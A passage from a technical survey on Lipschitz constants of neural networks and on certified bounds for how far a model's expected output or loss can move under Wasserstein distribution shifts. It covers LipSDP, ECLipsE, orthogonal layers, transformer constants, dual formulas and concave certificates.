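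The looseness depends on how the weights express the function. The running example can also be written as

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big).$$

Every weight is now 1 or −1, and the product is exactly 1.

A tighter bound doesn't always help, because ordinary networks have large true Lipschitz constants. Brau and colleagues start at a test image and move towards the decision boundary of a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. The margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, falls from 10.2 to 0 over a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. The average slope is therefore about 146, so the vector of scores has a Lipschitz constant of at least 103, whatever method is used to bound it.

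The computed spectral norm must not be smaller than the true value. Many programs compute it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the largest singular value from below. For a matrix with singular values 2 and 1.9, starting from an equal mixture of the two singular directions gives a first estimate of 1.95. The same relative error in each of 50 layers makes the product of their estimated norms 3.5 times too small. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the value from above. For the same matrix it gives 2.76, then 2.32, then 2.13, so stopping early still gives an upper bound.

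Programming errors can also invalidate a certificate. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a formally verified certifier and found exploitable flaws in the standard code for one kind of network. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a network's predictions on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks within the certified radius succeeded on a larger share.

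### Semidefinite programs

A tighter method tracks how the hidden units move together. When the input to a ReLU changes by v, its output changes by some h between 0 and v, so h(v − h) ≥ 0. In the running example, both units receive the same change d. If their outputs change by p and q, the network's output changes by p − q, and some algebra gives

$$d^2-(p-q)^2=2p(d-p)+2q(d-q)+(d-p-q)^2.$$

No term on the right can be negative, so |p − q| is at most |d|, and the constant is at most 1.

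LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for such a proof automatically. It gives each hidden unit a non-negative weight and collects the weights in a diagonal matrix Λ. For one hidden layer, it looks for the smallest γ for which some Λ leaves the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & -W_1^{\mathsf T}\Lambda & 0\\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda & -W_2^{\mathsf T}\\ 0 & -W_2 & \gamma I\end{bmatrix}$$

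without negative eigenvalues. The network then has Lipschitz constant √γ. Setting Λ = I and γ = 1 reproduces the identity above. Deeper networks add one block per layer. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest bounds of any method with a polynomial-time guarantee, but even its faster versions scale much worse than the product of norms. The matrix has a row for every neuron. Ten layers of 1,000 units each need more than 10,000 rows and 100 million entries.

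LipSDP originally had three versions, with different trade-offs between accuracy and speed. A later counterexample invalidated the most accurate version, and Xu and Sivaranjani build only on the other two.

Their own method, ECLipsE, splits the large matrix condition exactly into a chain of small ones, each the size of one layer, and then chooses the weights layer by layer. A quicker version, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all units in layer i the same weight λᵢ and needs no optimisation at all. Starting from M₀ = I, it computes

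$$F_i=W_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^{\mathsf T},\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{2}{\|F_i\|},\qquad M_i=\lambda_i I-\frac{\lambda_i^2}{4}F_i$$

for each hidden layer. The certified constant is the square root of ‖F‖ at the output layer. In the running example, λ₁ is 1 and the constant comes out as √2, halfway (as a ratio) between the true 1 and the product's 2. The slower ECLipsE gives 1, because with a single hidden layer its one small problem is the whole of LipSDP. On deep networks, Xu and Sivaranjani report speed-ups of up to several thousand times over earlier methods, with bounds close to theirs or better.

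All of these methods read only the weights and ignore the biases. Consider

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1).$$

The first unit is on when x is above 0 and the second when x is below −1, so they are never on together and g has Lipschitz constant 1. But ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same weights, and between −1 and 1 both of its units are on and its slope is 2. A method that cannot distinguish the two networks must return at least 2 for both, and LipSDP returns exactly 2.

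When a neural network controls a machine, a Lipschitz constant for the network alone leaves out information about the machine. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) bound the sensitivity of the whole loop. The full semidefinite program for the loop grows with the total number of neurons, while multiplying the constants of the network and the machine takes little computation but can give a bound that is much too large. They instead bound the early layers with a fast Lipschitz method and keep the last two layers in the program, so its size does not depend on the network's depth.

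### Searching the activation patterns

For ReLU networks, an exact answer is possible in principle. As long as the same units stay on, the network is an ordinary linear map plus a constant. Let the diagonal matrix D_h have a 1 for each unit of hidden layer h that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Jordan and Dimakis proved in 2020 that the smallest constant is

$$L=\max_{D}\ \big\|W_{H+1}D_HW_H\cdots D_1W_1\big\|,$$

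where the maximum runs over the patterns that some input produces. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*. It requires the network to be in general position, a technical condition that fails only for a negligible set of weights.

The running example has two units and therefore four conceivable patterns. No input turns on the second unit alone, so only three of them occur. Their slopes are 0, 1 and 0, with a maximum of 1.

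Twenty units have about a million conceivable patterns, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Most may be unreachable, but finding out which ones is a large part of the work. Le and colleagues illustrate their exact bounds on a classifier with two inputs and eight hidden units, and call a scan of every reachable pattern impractical for larger networks. Checking only the patterns that occur at the data points is quick, but it gives only a lower bound on L, as sampled gradients do.

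The methods compare as follows on the two small networks:

| Method | Main cost | Constant for f | Constant for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | One singular value per layer | 2 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | One closed formula per layer | 1.41 | 2 |
| LipSDP | A matrix with a row for every neuron | 1 | 2 |
| Activation patterns | Up to 2ᴺ patterns for N units | 1 | 1 |

With ρ = 0.005, the first column of constants lets the mean of f move by 0.01, 0.0071, 0.005 and 0.005.

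### Matching the norm to the ground distance

Nearly all of these tools return L for the Euclidean norm, but L depends on the ground distance. If the ground distance is the p-norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute coordinate changes, then L is the largest q-norm of the gradient over the inputs, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. When the ground distance is the largest absolute coordinate change (p = ∞), the q-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When it is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes (p = 1), the q-norm is the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries.

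Computing the constant directly in the right norm is best. The alternative is to convert a Euclidean constant L₂. For an input with n coordinates, the Euclidean length of a change is at most √n times its largest coordinate change, so

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L_2\,\|x-y\|_2\le\sqrt n\,L_2\,\|x-y\|_\infty.$$

The converted constant is √n·L₂, where n is the number of input values. The factor √n is about 55 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for one of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528.

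This factor is sometimes necessary. The average brightness of an image has Euclidean constant 1/√n and constant 1 for the largest change, exactly as the conversion gives. But a function that reads a single pixel has constant 1 in both norms, so the conversion overstates its constant by the full factor of 55 or 388. Converting in the opposite direction adds no factor, since the largest coordinate change never exceeds the Euclidean length, but the result can still be too large. For average brightness, it gives a Euclidean constant of 1 instead of 1/√n.

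The output norm can add another factor. Le and colleagues bound a classifier's loss under input changes measured in the r-norm. For r above 2, their conversion from Euclidean constants introduces a factor of (nK)^(1/2 − 1/r), where n is the number of input coordinates and K is the number of classes. With 150,528 coordinates, 1,000 classes and the largest-change norm (r = ∞), the factor is about 12,000.

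### Global and local constants

For an order-1 ball, it is unsafe to use a Lipschitz constant that holds only near the data, because a network may be nearly flat around its usual inputs and steep elsewhere. Suppose the nominal inputs are uniform on the interval from 2 to 3, where the running example always outputs 1 and its local constant is 0. Moving a share ρ/2 of the mass from near 2 to 0 shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of about ρ and lowers the output for each moved input from 1 to 0. The mean output therefore falls by about ρ/2, or 0.0025 for ρ = 0.005, even though multiplying the local constant by ρ gives a bound of 0.

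The same failure occurs at every finite order, though it gets smaller as the order rises. At order 2, a share of ρ²/4 can move from 2 to 0 within the radius. That still lowers the mean by about six millionths.

At order infinity, no input moves farther than ρ. All shifted inputs then stay between 2 − ρ and 3 + ρ, where f is still flat if ρ is at most 1, and the local constant 0 is valid. In general, a local constant works for an order-infinity ball if it bounds the gradient at every point within ρ of the nominal inputs. It can even differ from input to input. Let L_ρ(x) be a constant that holds within distance ρ of x. Applying it to each coupled pair gives

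$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[f]-\mathbb E_P[f]\big|\le\rho\,\mathbb E_P\big[L_\rho(X)\big].$$

If half the nominal inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and half on [2, 3], the average local constant is 1/2, and the bound is half the one given by the global constant.

A third case is a restricted input space. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1 before and after any shift, so a constant valid on that whole box is enough for every Wasserstein order. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, presents a program analysis that computes a proven constant on any box of inputs. The paper uses it to establish a weaker property, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which requires that two inputs drawn from the same distribution, if they are close, satisfy the Lipschitz inequality with high probability. That property can't replace L in the shift bound, because a coupling pairs an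 input from P with one from Q, and Q may put its mass where P has almost none.

### Layers built to have constant 1

Instead of measuring L after training, engineers can fix it beforehand. If every layer has constant 1, so does the network, and the product of norms is a certificate that needs no search. Researchers have proposed many such layers. Four typical constructions start from a matrix θ of freely trainable numbers, which is square in the second and third rows:

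| Construction | Formula | Singular values or slope |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | W = θ/‖θ‖ | The largest singular value is 1, the rest may be smaller |
| Matrix exponential | W = exp(θ − θᵀ) | All equal 1 |
| Cayley transform | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = θ − θᵀ | All equal 1 |
| Convex potential layer | x ↦ x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀReLU(θx + b) | Slope between −1 and 1 in every direction |

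The last construction includes its own activation function. For a single input with θ = 1 and b = 0, it is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

Spectral normalisation is the easiest to add, but it can make the network much flatter than the constraint requires. Dividing each layer of the running example by √2 gives a certified constant of 1, but a true steepest slope of only 1/2. Li and colleagues discuss a related problem in training, which passes a signal backwards through the layers to find how each weight affects the error. A layer with constant 1 can shrink this signal but never enlarge it, so little of it may remain after many layers. Orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, preserve the signal's length. Activations that sort their inputs or take absolute values also preserve it, while ReLU removes the part that belongs to negative inputs.

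Convolutions, which slide one small filter across an image, are harder to make orthogonal. Li and colleagues built orthogonal convolutions from smaller orthogonal pieces. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids trainable filters. It proves that a filter on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

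To keep those matrices orthogonal during training, Hu and colleagues multiply each one by the exponential of a small antisymmetric matrix instead of adding a correction to it. They approximate the exponential by the first few terms of its series and, once per pass through the data, replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This kept computation low enough to train networks with up to two billion parameters. However, the method can introduce rounding errors, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline.

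### What constant-1 networks achieve, and what they lose

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy at a radius ε. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of class within distance ε. For a network with Euclidean constant L, the proof needs only the margin: the class cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

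Certified accuracy is also a lower limit on the accuracy after any order-infinity shift of radius ε away from the test images, provided that the correct labels stay the same. Hu and colleagues report these percentages for LipNeXt:

| Images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
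| CIFAR-10 with generated images added | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with generated images added | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. The radii are small. A perturbation of Euclidean size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each color value by about two thirds of a brightness step on the 255-step scale.

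On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 41.2% is only half a point above the 40.7% of an earlier network, BRONet, which has 86 million parameters but also trained on generated images. The gain is larger at radius 1, where LipNeXt reaches 22.4% and the best earlier constant-based network 14.2%. A larger network does not always have higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, growing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about five points of certified accuracy.

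The constraint lowers clean accuracy considerably. The best unconstrained networks exceed 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, though many were pretrained on far larger collections of images, which accounts for some of the gap. LipNeXt allows a cleaner comparison. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter version twice on ImageNet, and its clean accuracy was 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1.

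Accuracy suffers when training demands wide margins and a small constant together, not because the constant is 1. Dividing any classifier's scores by its constant L gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same decisions. This also divides the margins by L, so the certified radii stay the same. The bound on expected outputs depends on scale too, so L means little until one compares Lρ with the range over which the output normally varies.

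### Attention and transformers

The product of layer norms gives no bound for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, because their attention layers have no finite global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and replaces each vector with a weighted average over the sequence. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors. Because the inputs determine the weights applied to them, the layer's slope can grow without limit.

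A one-dimensional example makes this concrete. Take three tokens with the values s, R and −R, and let the weight on each be proportional to the exponential of its product with s. The output for the first token is

$$\frac{s\,e^{s^2}+R\,e^{sR}-R\,e^{-sR}}{e^{s^2}+e^{sR}+e^{-sR}}.$$

Near s = 0, its slope is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. No finite Lipschitz constant holds for every R, but one exists if R is bounded.

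For bounded inputs, Le and colleagues combine earlier results by Castin and colleagues into a bound for a whole transformer with H blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a small feed-forward network, both preceded by a normalisation step and both bypassed by a skip connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Apart from the constants of the first and last layers, the bound is

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H}\big(1+L^{(h)}_{\text{norm}}L^{(h)}_{\text{att}}\big)\big(1+L^{(h)}_{\text{norm}}L^{(h)}_{\text{ff}}\big).$$

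The 1 in each factor comes from the skip connection. For a sequence of n tokens, the bound on the attention constant grows like √n. One reason is that changing a single token can change the output at all n positions, and the Euclidean length of n equal changes is √n times the length of one. The product therefore grows like n^(H/2). With 1,024 tokens and 12 blocks, that factor alone is about 10¹⁸.

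Brau and colleagues list attempts to make attention less steep. One replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, but its Lipschitz constant still grows with sequence length. Another, LipsFormer (2023), uses a rescaled cosine similarity. LipsFormer also replaces the usual normalisation step, which divides each vector by the spread of its entries and so amplifies tiny differences when the entries are nearly equal.

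Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, went further and capped the weights after every training step. They removed the normalisation steps and divided the dot products by the vector length d instead of the usual √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its input vectors have an average squared entry of at most 1. They also changed the skip connections. Adding a block of constant 1 to its own input can double the constant at every layer, so for N layers they used

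$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which keeps it at 1. Their ground distance is the largest root-mean-square change in any one token's vector.

On a small scale this worked well. A two-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 2 predicted characters in Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy, and its loss was lower than that of a public baseline, though the researchers caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

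| Cap on weight norms | Certified constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (standard transformer) | None | 39.4% |

The third network also needed four times as much text as the standard one. A constant of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful bound in practice. It is this large because a higher cap raises the constant of every block and also raises the limit on vector size, which the attention constant depends on. The feed-forward part of a single block can have a constant of 227 when both its weight matrices reach the cap of 16.

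The true constant may be far smaller than the certified one. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the third network was 160, against 148,480 in the standard transformer, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their network operates far from the worst case the bound allows. They leave tighter methods, such as those based on LipSDP, to later work. As of 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows much of its layout from transformers but leaves out attention. For an existing transformer, the main alternative is to add random noise to its input, which gives the output averaged over the noise a finite constant whatever the architecture.

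## How far the bound lies from the true worst case

The mean output of a particular network may move much less than Lρ. For a given f and P, the worst-case expectation is the largest value of E_Q[f] over all Q in the Wasserstein ball. How far it falls below the bound depends on where the steep parts of f lie relative to the nominal inputs and how far they extend, neither of which can be determined from L.

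### The exact worst case

At order 1, the worst-case expectation equals the solution of a problem in a single variable:

$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[f]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big(\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_y\big(f(y)-\lambda\,d(X,y)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

The equality reduces the left side, which ranges over infinitely many distributions, to an expression involving only P and one number λ. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove it for every f that has a finite average under P and is upper semicontinuous, which means that f may jump as long as it takes the higher value at the jump. Continuous functions and indicators of closed events both qualify. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, published a very similar theorem for every finite order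 p, with ρ^p and d^p in place of ρ and d.

Moving probability mass can raise the average output, and λ is the penalty for each unit of distance that a unit of mass moves. Mass at x can stay there, which yields f(x), or move to y, which yields f(y) minus the penalty λd(x, y). The supremum over y is the best net result for mass that starts at x. The term λρ adds back the largest possible total penalty, since the average distance moved is at most ρ.

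One half of the theorem takes a single line. For any coupling (X, Y) whose average move is at most ρ, and any λ ≥ 0,

$$\mathbb E[f(Y)]=\mathbb E\big[f(Y)-\lambda d(X,Y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E[d(X,Y)]\le\mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_y\big(f(y)-\lambda d(X,y)\big)\Big]+\lambda\rho.$$

Every λ therefore gives a valid upper bound. The hard half of the theorem is that the best λ leaves no gap.

Setting λ = L gives the Lipschitz bound. For every y, f(y) − L d(x, y) is at most f(x), with equality at y = x, so the supremum is f(x) and the right side becomes E_P[f] + Lρ. The Lipschitz bound is exact when no λ below L makes the right side smaller.

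In the running example, P is uniform between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, the total is largest if all mass moves up to 1, where the output peaks, which gives 1 − λ(½ − ρ). When λ is 1 or more, all mass stays in place and the total is ½ + λρ. For ρ below ½, the minimum over λ is at λ = 1, so the worst case is 0.5 + ρ and the Lipschitz bound is exact. For larger ρ, the minimum is at λ = 0. The radius is then large enough to move every input to 1, so the worst case stays at 1 while the Lipschitz bound 0.5 + ρ keeps growing.

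If a worst-case distribution exists, it moves mass at x to a point y that maximises f(y) − λd(x, y), where λ is the optimal multiplier, and it uses the whole radius unless λ is zero. When P consists of N equally weighted data points, Gao and Kleywegt show that such a distribution needs at most N + 1 points. Each data point stays where it is or moves to one place, except that one data point's mass may be split between two places.

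The supremum over y is hard to compute for a large network because it is the global maximum of a non-convex function of the input, and it must be found separately for each nominal input. A gradient search may stop at a lower value, which would make the right side too small to be a guaranteed bound. The formula is exact, but certifying its value requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, and the simplest way to get one is to use Lipschitz constants.

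### Slopes that start at nominal inputs

At order 1, the worst-case expectation is a concave function of the radius ρ, because the right side of the formula is a minimum of straight lines in ρ. Each further unit of radius therefore adds no more to the expectation than the one before, and the average increase per unit of radius is greatest for small shifts.

The dual also gives the best constant for a particular P. Let L_P be the steepest upward slope of any line segment that starts on the graph of f above a nominal input and ends anywhere on the graph, ignoring nominal inputs of total probability zero. When λ = L_P in the dual, moving nominal mass raises f by at most λ times the distance moved, so the mean rises by at most L_Pρ. No smaller multiple of ρ works at every radius, because some nominal inputs would have a segment steeper than the smaller constant, and moving a little of their mass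 along it would break the bound. L_P never exceeds L, which is the steepest slope between any two points on the graph.

Le and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. Their function is

$$h(x)=\begin{cases}|x| & \text{if } |x|\le1,\\ \tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and P is a point mass at 2. The function has constant 1, because its slope is 1 between 0 and 1. To the right of 2, however, the slope is ½, and any segment from 2 to a point on the left climbs even less. The mean can rise by exactly ρ/2, half of the Lipschitz bound, at every radius.

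Replacing h with −h in the calculation gives the largest possible fall in the mean. Starting from 2, the largest drop in h per unit distance comes from moving to 0, where h is lower by 1.5 over a distance of 2. The mean can therefore fall by as much as ¾ρ for radii up to 2. The bound Lρ holds for both rises and falls, but it is larger than the true worst case for each.

In the running example with nominal inputs uniform between 2 and 3, sending mass from near 2 to 0 lowers the mean by about ρ/2. Solving the dual gives the exact worst-case fall,

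$$2\Big(\sqrt{1+\rho/2}-1\Big),$$

which is 0.002498 for ρ = 0.005. It is slightly below ρ/2 because only an infinitesimal share of the mass starts at exactly 2, and the rest has farther to go. The Lipschitz bound is 0.005.

### Convex functions on an unlimited input space

The Lipschitz bound is exact for every convex function with Lipschitz constant L if inputs can lie anywhere in n-dimensional space. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved this in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) for nominal distributions made up of data points, and Kuhn and colleagues prove it in their survey for general nominal distributions. This holds because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line. The function's average slope between any nominal input and a point in the steepest direction therefore gets arbitrarily close to L if the point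 is far enough away.

The worst shifts move a small share q of the mass by a distance ρ/q, and their effect grows as q shrinks. For the single unit ReLU(x − 1), with P a point mass at 0 and ρ = 0.005, moving 0.1% of the mass to 5 raises the mean by 0.004, and moving 0.001% to 500 raises it by 0.00499. The rise approaches 0.005, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. The full bound still applies even though the function is flat around the nominal input.

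The theorem requires both unbounded inputs and convexity. If the inputs must lie between 0 and 2, moving mass from 0 to 2 raises the output most per unit of distance, at a slope of ½, so the mean output can rise by only ρ/2. Pixel values have such limits, so the theorem does not apply to images. The usual losses of linear models are convex in the input, but a network that subtracts one hidden unit from another generally is not. Kuhn and colleagues note in their 2019 tutorial that finding L, which the bound requires, can be NP-hard even for simple convex functions.

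Whether the bound is exact also depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance, because moving probability mass a long way uses up more of the radius at higher orders. For ReLU(x − 1) and a point mass at 0, the expected output at order 2 rises most when some of the mass moves to 2. That rise is ρ²/4, or about six millionths for ρ = 0.005. The Lipschitz bound is still 0.005, which is 800 times too large.

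Gao and Kleywegt capture the role of distant inputs with a growth rate κ, the steepest average slope of f on journeys to infinity:

$$\kappa=\limsup_{d(y,x_0)\to\infty}\frac{f(y)-f(x_0)}{d(y,x_0)}.$$

The choice of starting point x₀ makes no difference. At any price below κ, mass could make an unlimited profit by travelling ever farther, so the dual is infinite there and the optimal price is at least κ. The supremum over y is never less than f(x). It follows that, for non-negative κ on an unbounded space,

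$$\kappa\rho\le\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[f]-\mathbb E_P[f]\le L\rho.$$

For convex Lipschitz functions, κ equals L, so the two ends coincide. The bound can also be exact when they differ. In the running example, κ is 0, but the bound is exact up to ρ = ½ because the nominal inputs lie on the steep part of f.

If f grows faster than the distance, as the squared error of a linear model does, κ and the worst case are both infinite. For that loss, moving a share q of the probability mass a distance ρ/q adds about q(ρ/q)² = ρ²/q to the mean, up to a constant factor, which grows without bound as q shrinks. The worst case for the same loss is finite over an order-2 ball.

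Kuhn and colleagues extend the convex result from the mean to the average over the worst share β of outcomes, a common risk measure in finance. At order 1, the largest possible rise in this average is exactly Lρ/β. With L = 1, ρ = 0.005 and β = 1%, that is 0.5. This is a hundred times the largest possible rise in the mean, because an adversary can concentrate the whole shift on the worst outcomes. For linear functions at order p, the factor 1/β becomes 1/β^(1/p), which gives a rise of 0.05 at order 2.

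### Upper and lower slopes for ReLU classifiers

A ReLU network is generally not convex, but some of its linear regions extend to infinity. Le and colleagues use this fact to bound a classifier's worst-case loss from above and below. The loss is either cross-entropy (the log loss on the correct class) or a margin loss, and shifts may change the inputs but not the labels.

Let J_D be the matrix of slopes of all the class scores in the region with activation pattern D. For the Euclidean distance, the upper slope is √2 times the largest spectral norm of J_D over all regions. The factor √2 bounds how fast the loss can change with the scores. The lower slope is

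$$l=\max\ (e_{k'}-e_k)^{\mathsf T}J_D\,u,$$

where e_k is the vector with a 1 in place k and 0 elsewhere. The maximum runs over pairs of different classes k and k′, regions D, and directions u of length 1 in which region D extends to infinity. It measures how fast the score of a wrong class k′ can gain on the correct class k during an endless journey. The theorem states that the worst-case expected loss over an order-1 ball lies between the nominal loss plus lρ and the nominal loss plus the upper slope times ρ.

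The proof of the lower half works like the proof for convex functions. It moves a vanishing share of the mass of a training example with label k far into region D in direction u. Over long distances, the loss grows at the rate at which the wrong score gains on the correct one, so the earlier part of the path contributes negligibly. In effect, l is a growth rate κ for this loss.

The slopes agree under two conditions on the region with the largest matrix norm. The difference between two class scores must be the output that changes fastest there, and the input direction that changes it fastest must stay inside the region forever. Le and colleagues show a small classifier with eight hidden units for which this happens. In three still smaller cases, with one input and the two scores g(x) and −g(x), the slopes are easy to find by hand:

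| Score g | Lower slope | Upper slope |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 2 | 2 |
| The function h of Le and colleagues | 1 | 2 |
| The running example f | 0 | 2 |

In the last row every region that extends to infinity is flat, so the lower slope carries no information.

The proof of the theorem's lower half relies on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. First, the input space must be unbounded, because the proof needs a region that extends to infinity. The lower half therefore doesn't apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Second, the data must contain an example of the class k that attains the maximum, because otherwise no mass can move in the way the proof describes. The upper half needs neither assumption.

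### The claim for smooth networks

Le and colleagues present a second theorem, for differentiable networks including transformers, as an extension to modern architectures. Its upper slope has the same form as before, with the largest Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) over all inputs. Its lower slope is the greatest rate, at any input, at which a wrong score gains on a correct one. According to the theorem, the worst-case loss is at least the nominal loss plus ρ times this lower slope, for every ρ > 0.

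That lower bound cannot hold in general, because it grows without limit even when the loss is bounded. Consider the two scores tanh(x) and −tanh(x), with every example in the first class. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−2 tanh x)), which always lies between about 0.13 and 2.13. The difference between the scores changes fastest at x = 0, at a rate of 2. By the theorem, the expected loss would therefore have to rise by at least 2ρ, which is impossible for any ρ above 1.

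The claimed minimum rise of 2ρ also fails at small radii. In this example the steepest slope of the cross-entropy itself is about 1.18, because the loss responds to the scores at only half its maximum rate where they change fastest. The ordinary Lipschitz bound therefore limits the rise to about 1.18ρ at every radius.

The error is in the extension from ReLU networks to smooth ones. According to the appendix, the proof of the lower bound is identical to the ReLU case, but the ReLU proof works only if the slope persists along an infinite ray. A smooth network can be steep near one point and flat everywhere else. Replacing the slope at a point with the limiting growth rate of the loss along a ray would repair the argument. The lower slope would then be zero for every network with bounded outputs, including any that ends in a tanh layer. The upper bound in the theorem is unaffected.

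### Concave certificates

A tighter upper bound has to take into account that steepness may not last. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, does this by replacing the straight line Lt with a curve. Chu, who is also one of Le's co-authors, starts from the growth function

$$\Delta(t)=\sup\{f(y)-f(x): x\text{ a nominal input},\ d(x,y)\le t\},$$

the most that the output can rise when one nominal input moves by at most t. For a function with constant L it is at most Lt, but it may be far smaller, and it can be finite for functions that have no Lipschitz constant.

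The growth function alone does not bound the mean, because a shift can move some mass far and leave the rest in place. The remedy is the least concave majorant C, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above Δ. One can picture it as a string stretched tightly over the graph of Δ. For a coupling with an average move of at most ρ,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E[f(Y)-f(X)]&\le\mathbb E\big[\Delta(d(X,Y))\big]\\
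&\le\mathbb E\big[C(d(X,Y))\big]\\
&\le C\big(\mathbb E[d(X,Y)]\big)\le C(\rho).
\end{aligned}$$

The first step uses the definition of Δ, and the second uses the fact that C lies above Δ. The third is Jensen's inequality, which applies because C is concave, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average. The last step holds because C never decreases. For order p, the same argument applies to the function Δ(t^(1/p)), with its concave majorant evaluated at ρ^p.

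In the running example, the nominal inputs lie between 2 and 3. Moving an input at 2 by less than 1 does not change the output. As the distance grows from 1 to 2, the largest possible fall in the output grows from 0 to 1, and it stays at 1 for larger distances. The smallest concave function above this curve runs straight from the origin to (2, 1), so C(ρ) = ρ/2 for small ρ. The certificate is 0.0025, slightly above the exact worst case of 0.002498.

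When P is a point mass, C(ρ) is the exact worst case, because a shift can reach it by splitting the mass between two distances. With several nominal inputs it may be too large, since Δ is computed as if every input were as sensitive as the most sensitive one. Chu therefore adds a lower bound, based on a shift that moves a share ρ/t of the mass at each nominal input x by a distance t, where t is at least ρ and is chosen for each input to give the largest rise. In the example, the best shift moves mass from x to 0, which lowers the mean by ρ/x per unit of mass at x. Averaged over the interval from 2 to 3, this is about 0.41ρ, or 0.0020, so the exact worst case lies between 0.0020 and 0.0025.

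The method also covers losses without a Lipschitz constant, such as √|x|. This function is infinitely steep at 0, but it never rises by more than √t over a distance t. Its certificate is √ρ, or about 0.071 for ρ = 0.005.

### Working through the layers

Computing Δ for a deep network is as hard as computing the dual, so Chu works layer by layer. An adversarial score of a layer is a concave, non-decreasing function F such that moving any input by at most t moves the layer's output by at most F(t). If one layer has score F₁ and the next has score F₂, then F₂(F₁(t)) is a score for the two together. The score of the whole loss, evaluated at ρ, bounds how much the mean loss can rise.

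Several common layers have scores that level off:

| Layer | Adversarial score | Slope at t = 0 | Limit for large t |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, one unit | 2 tanh(t/2) | 1 | 2 |
| Normalisation of n values, with constant c | t/√(t²/4n + c) | 1/√c | 2√n |
| Linear layer W | ‖W‖t | ‖W‖ | none |
| ReLU | t | 1 | none |

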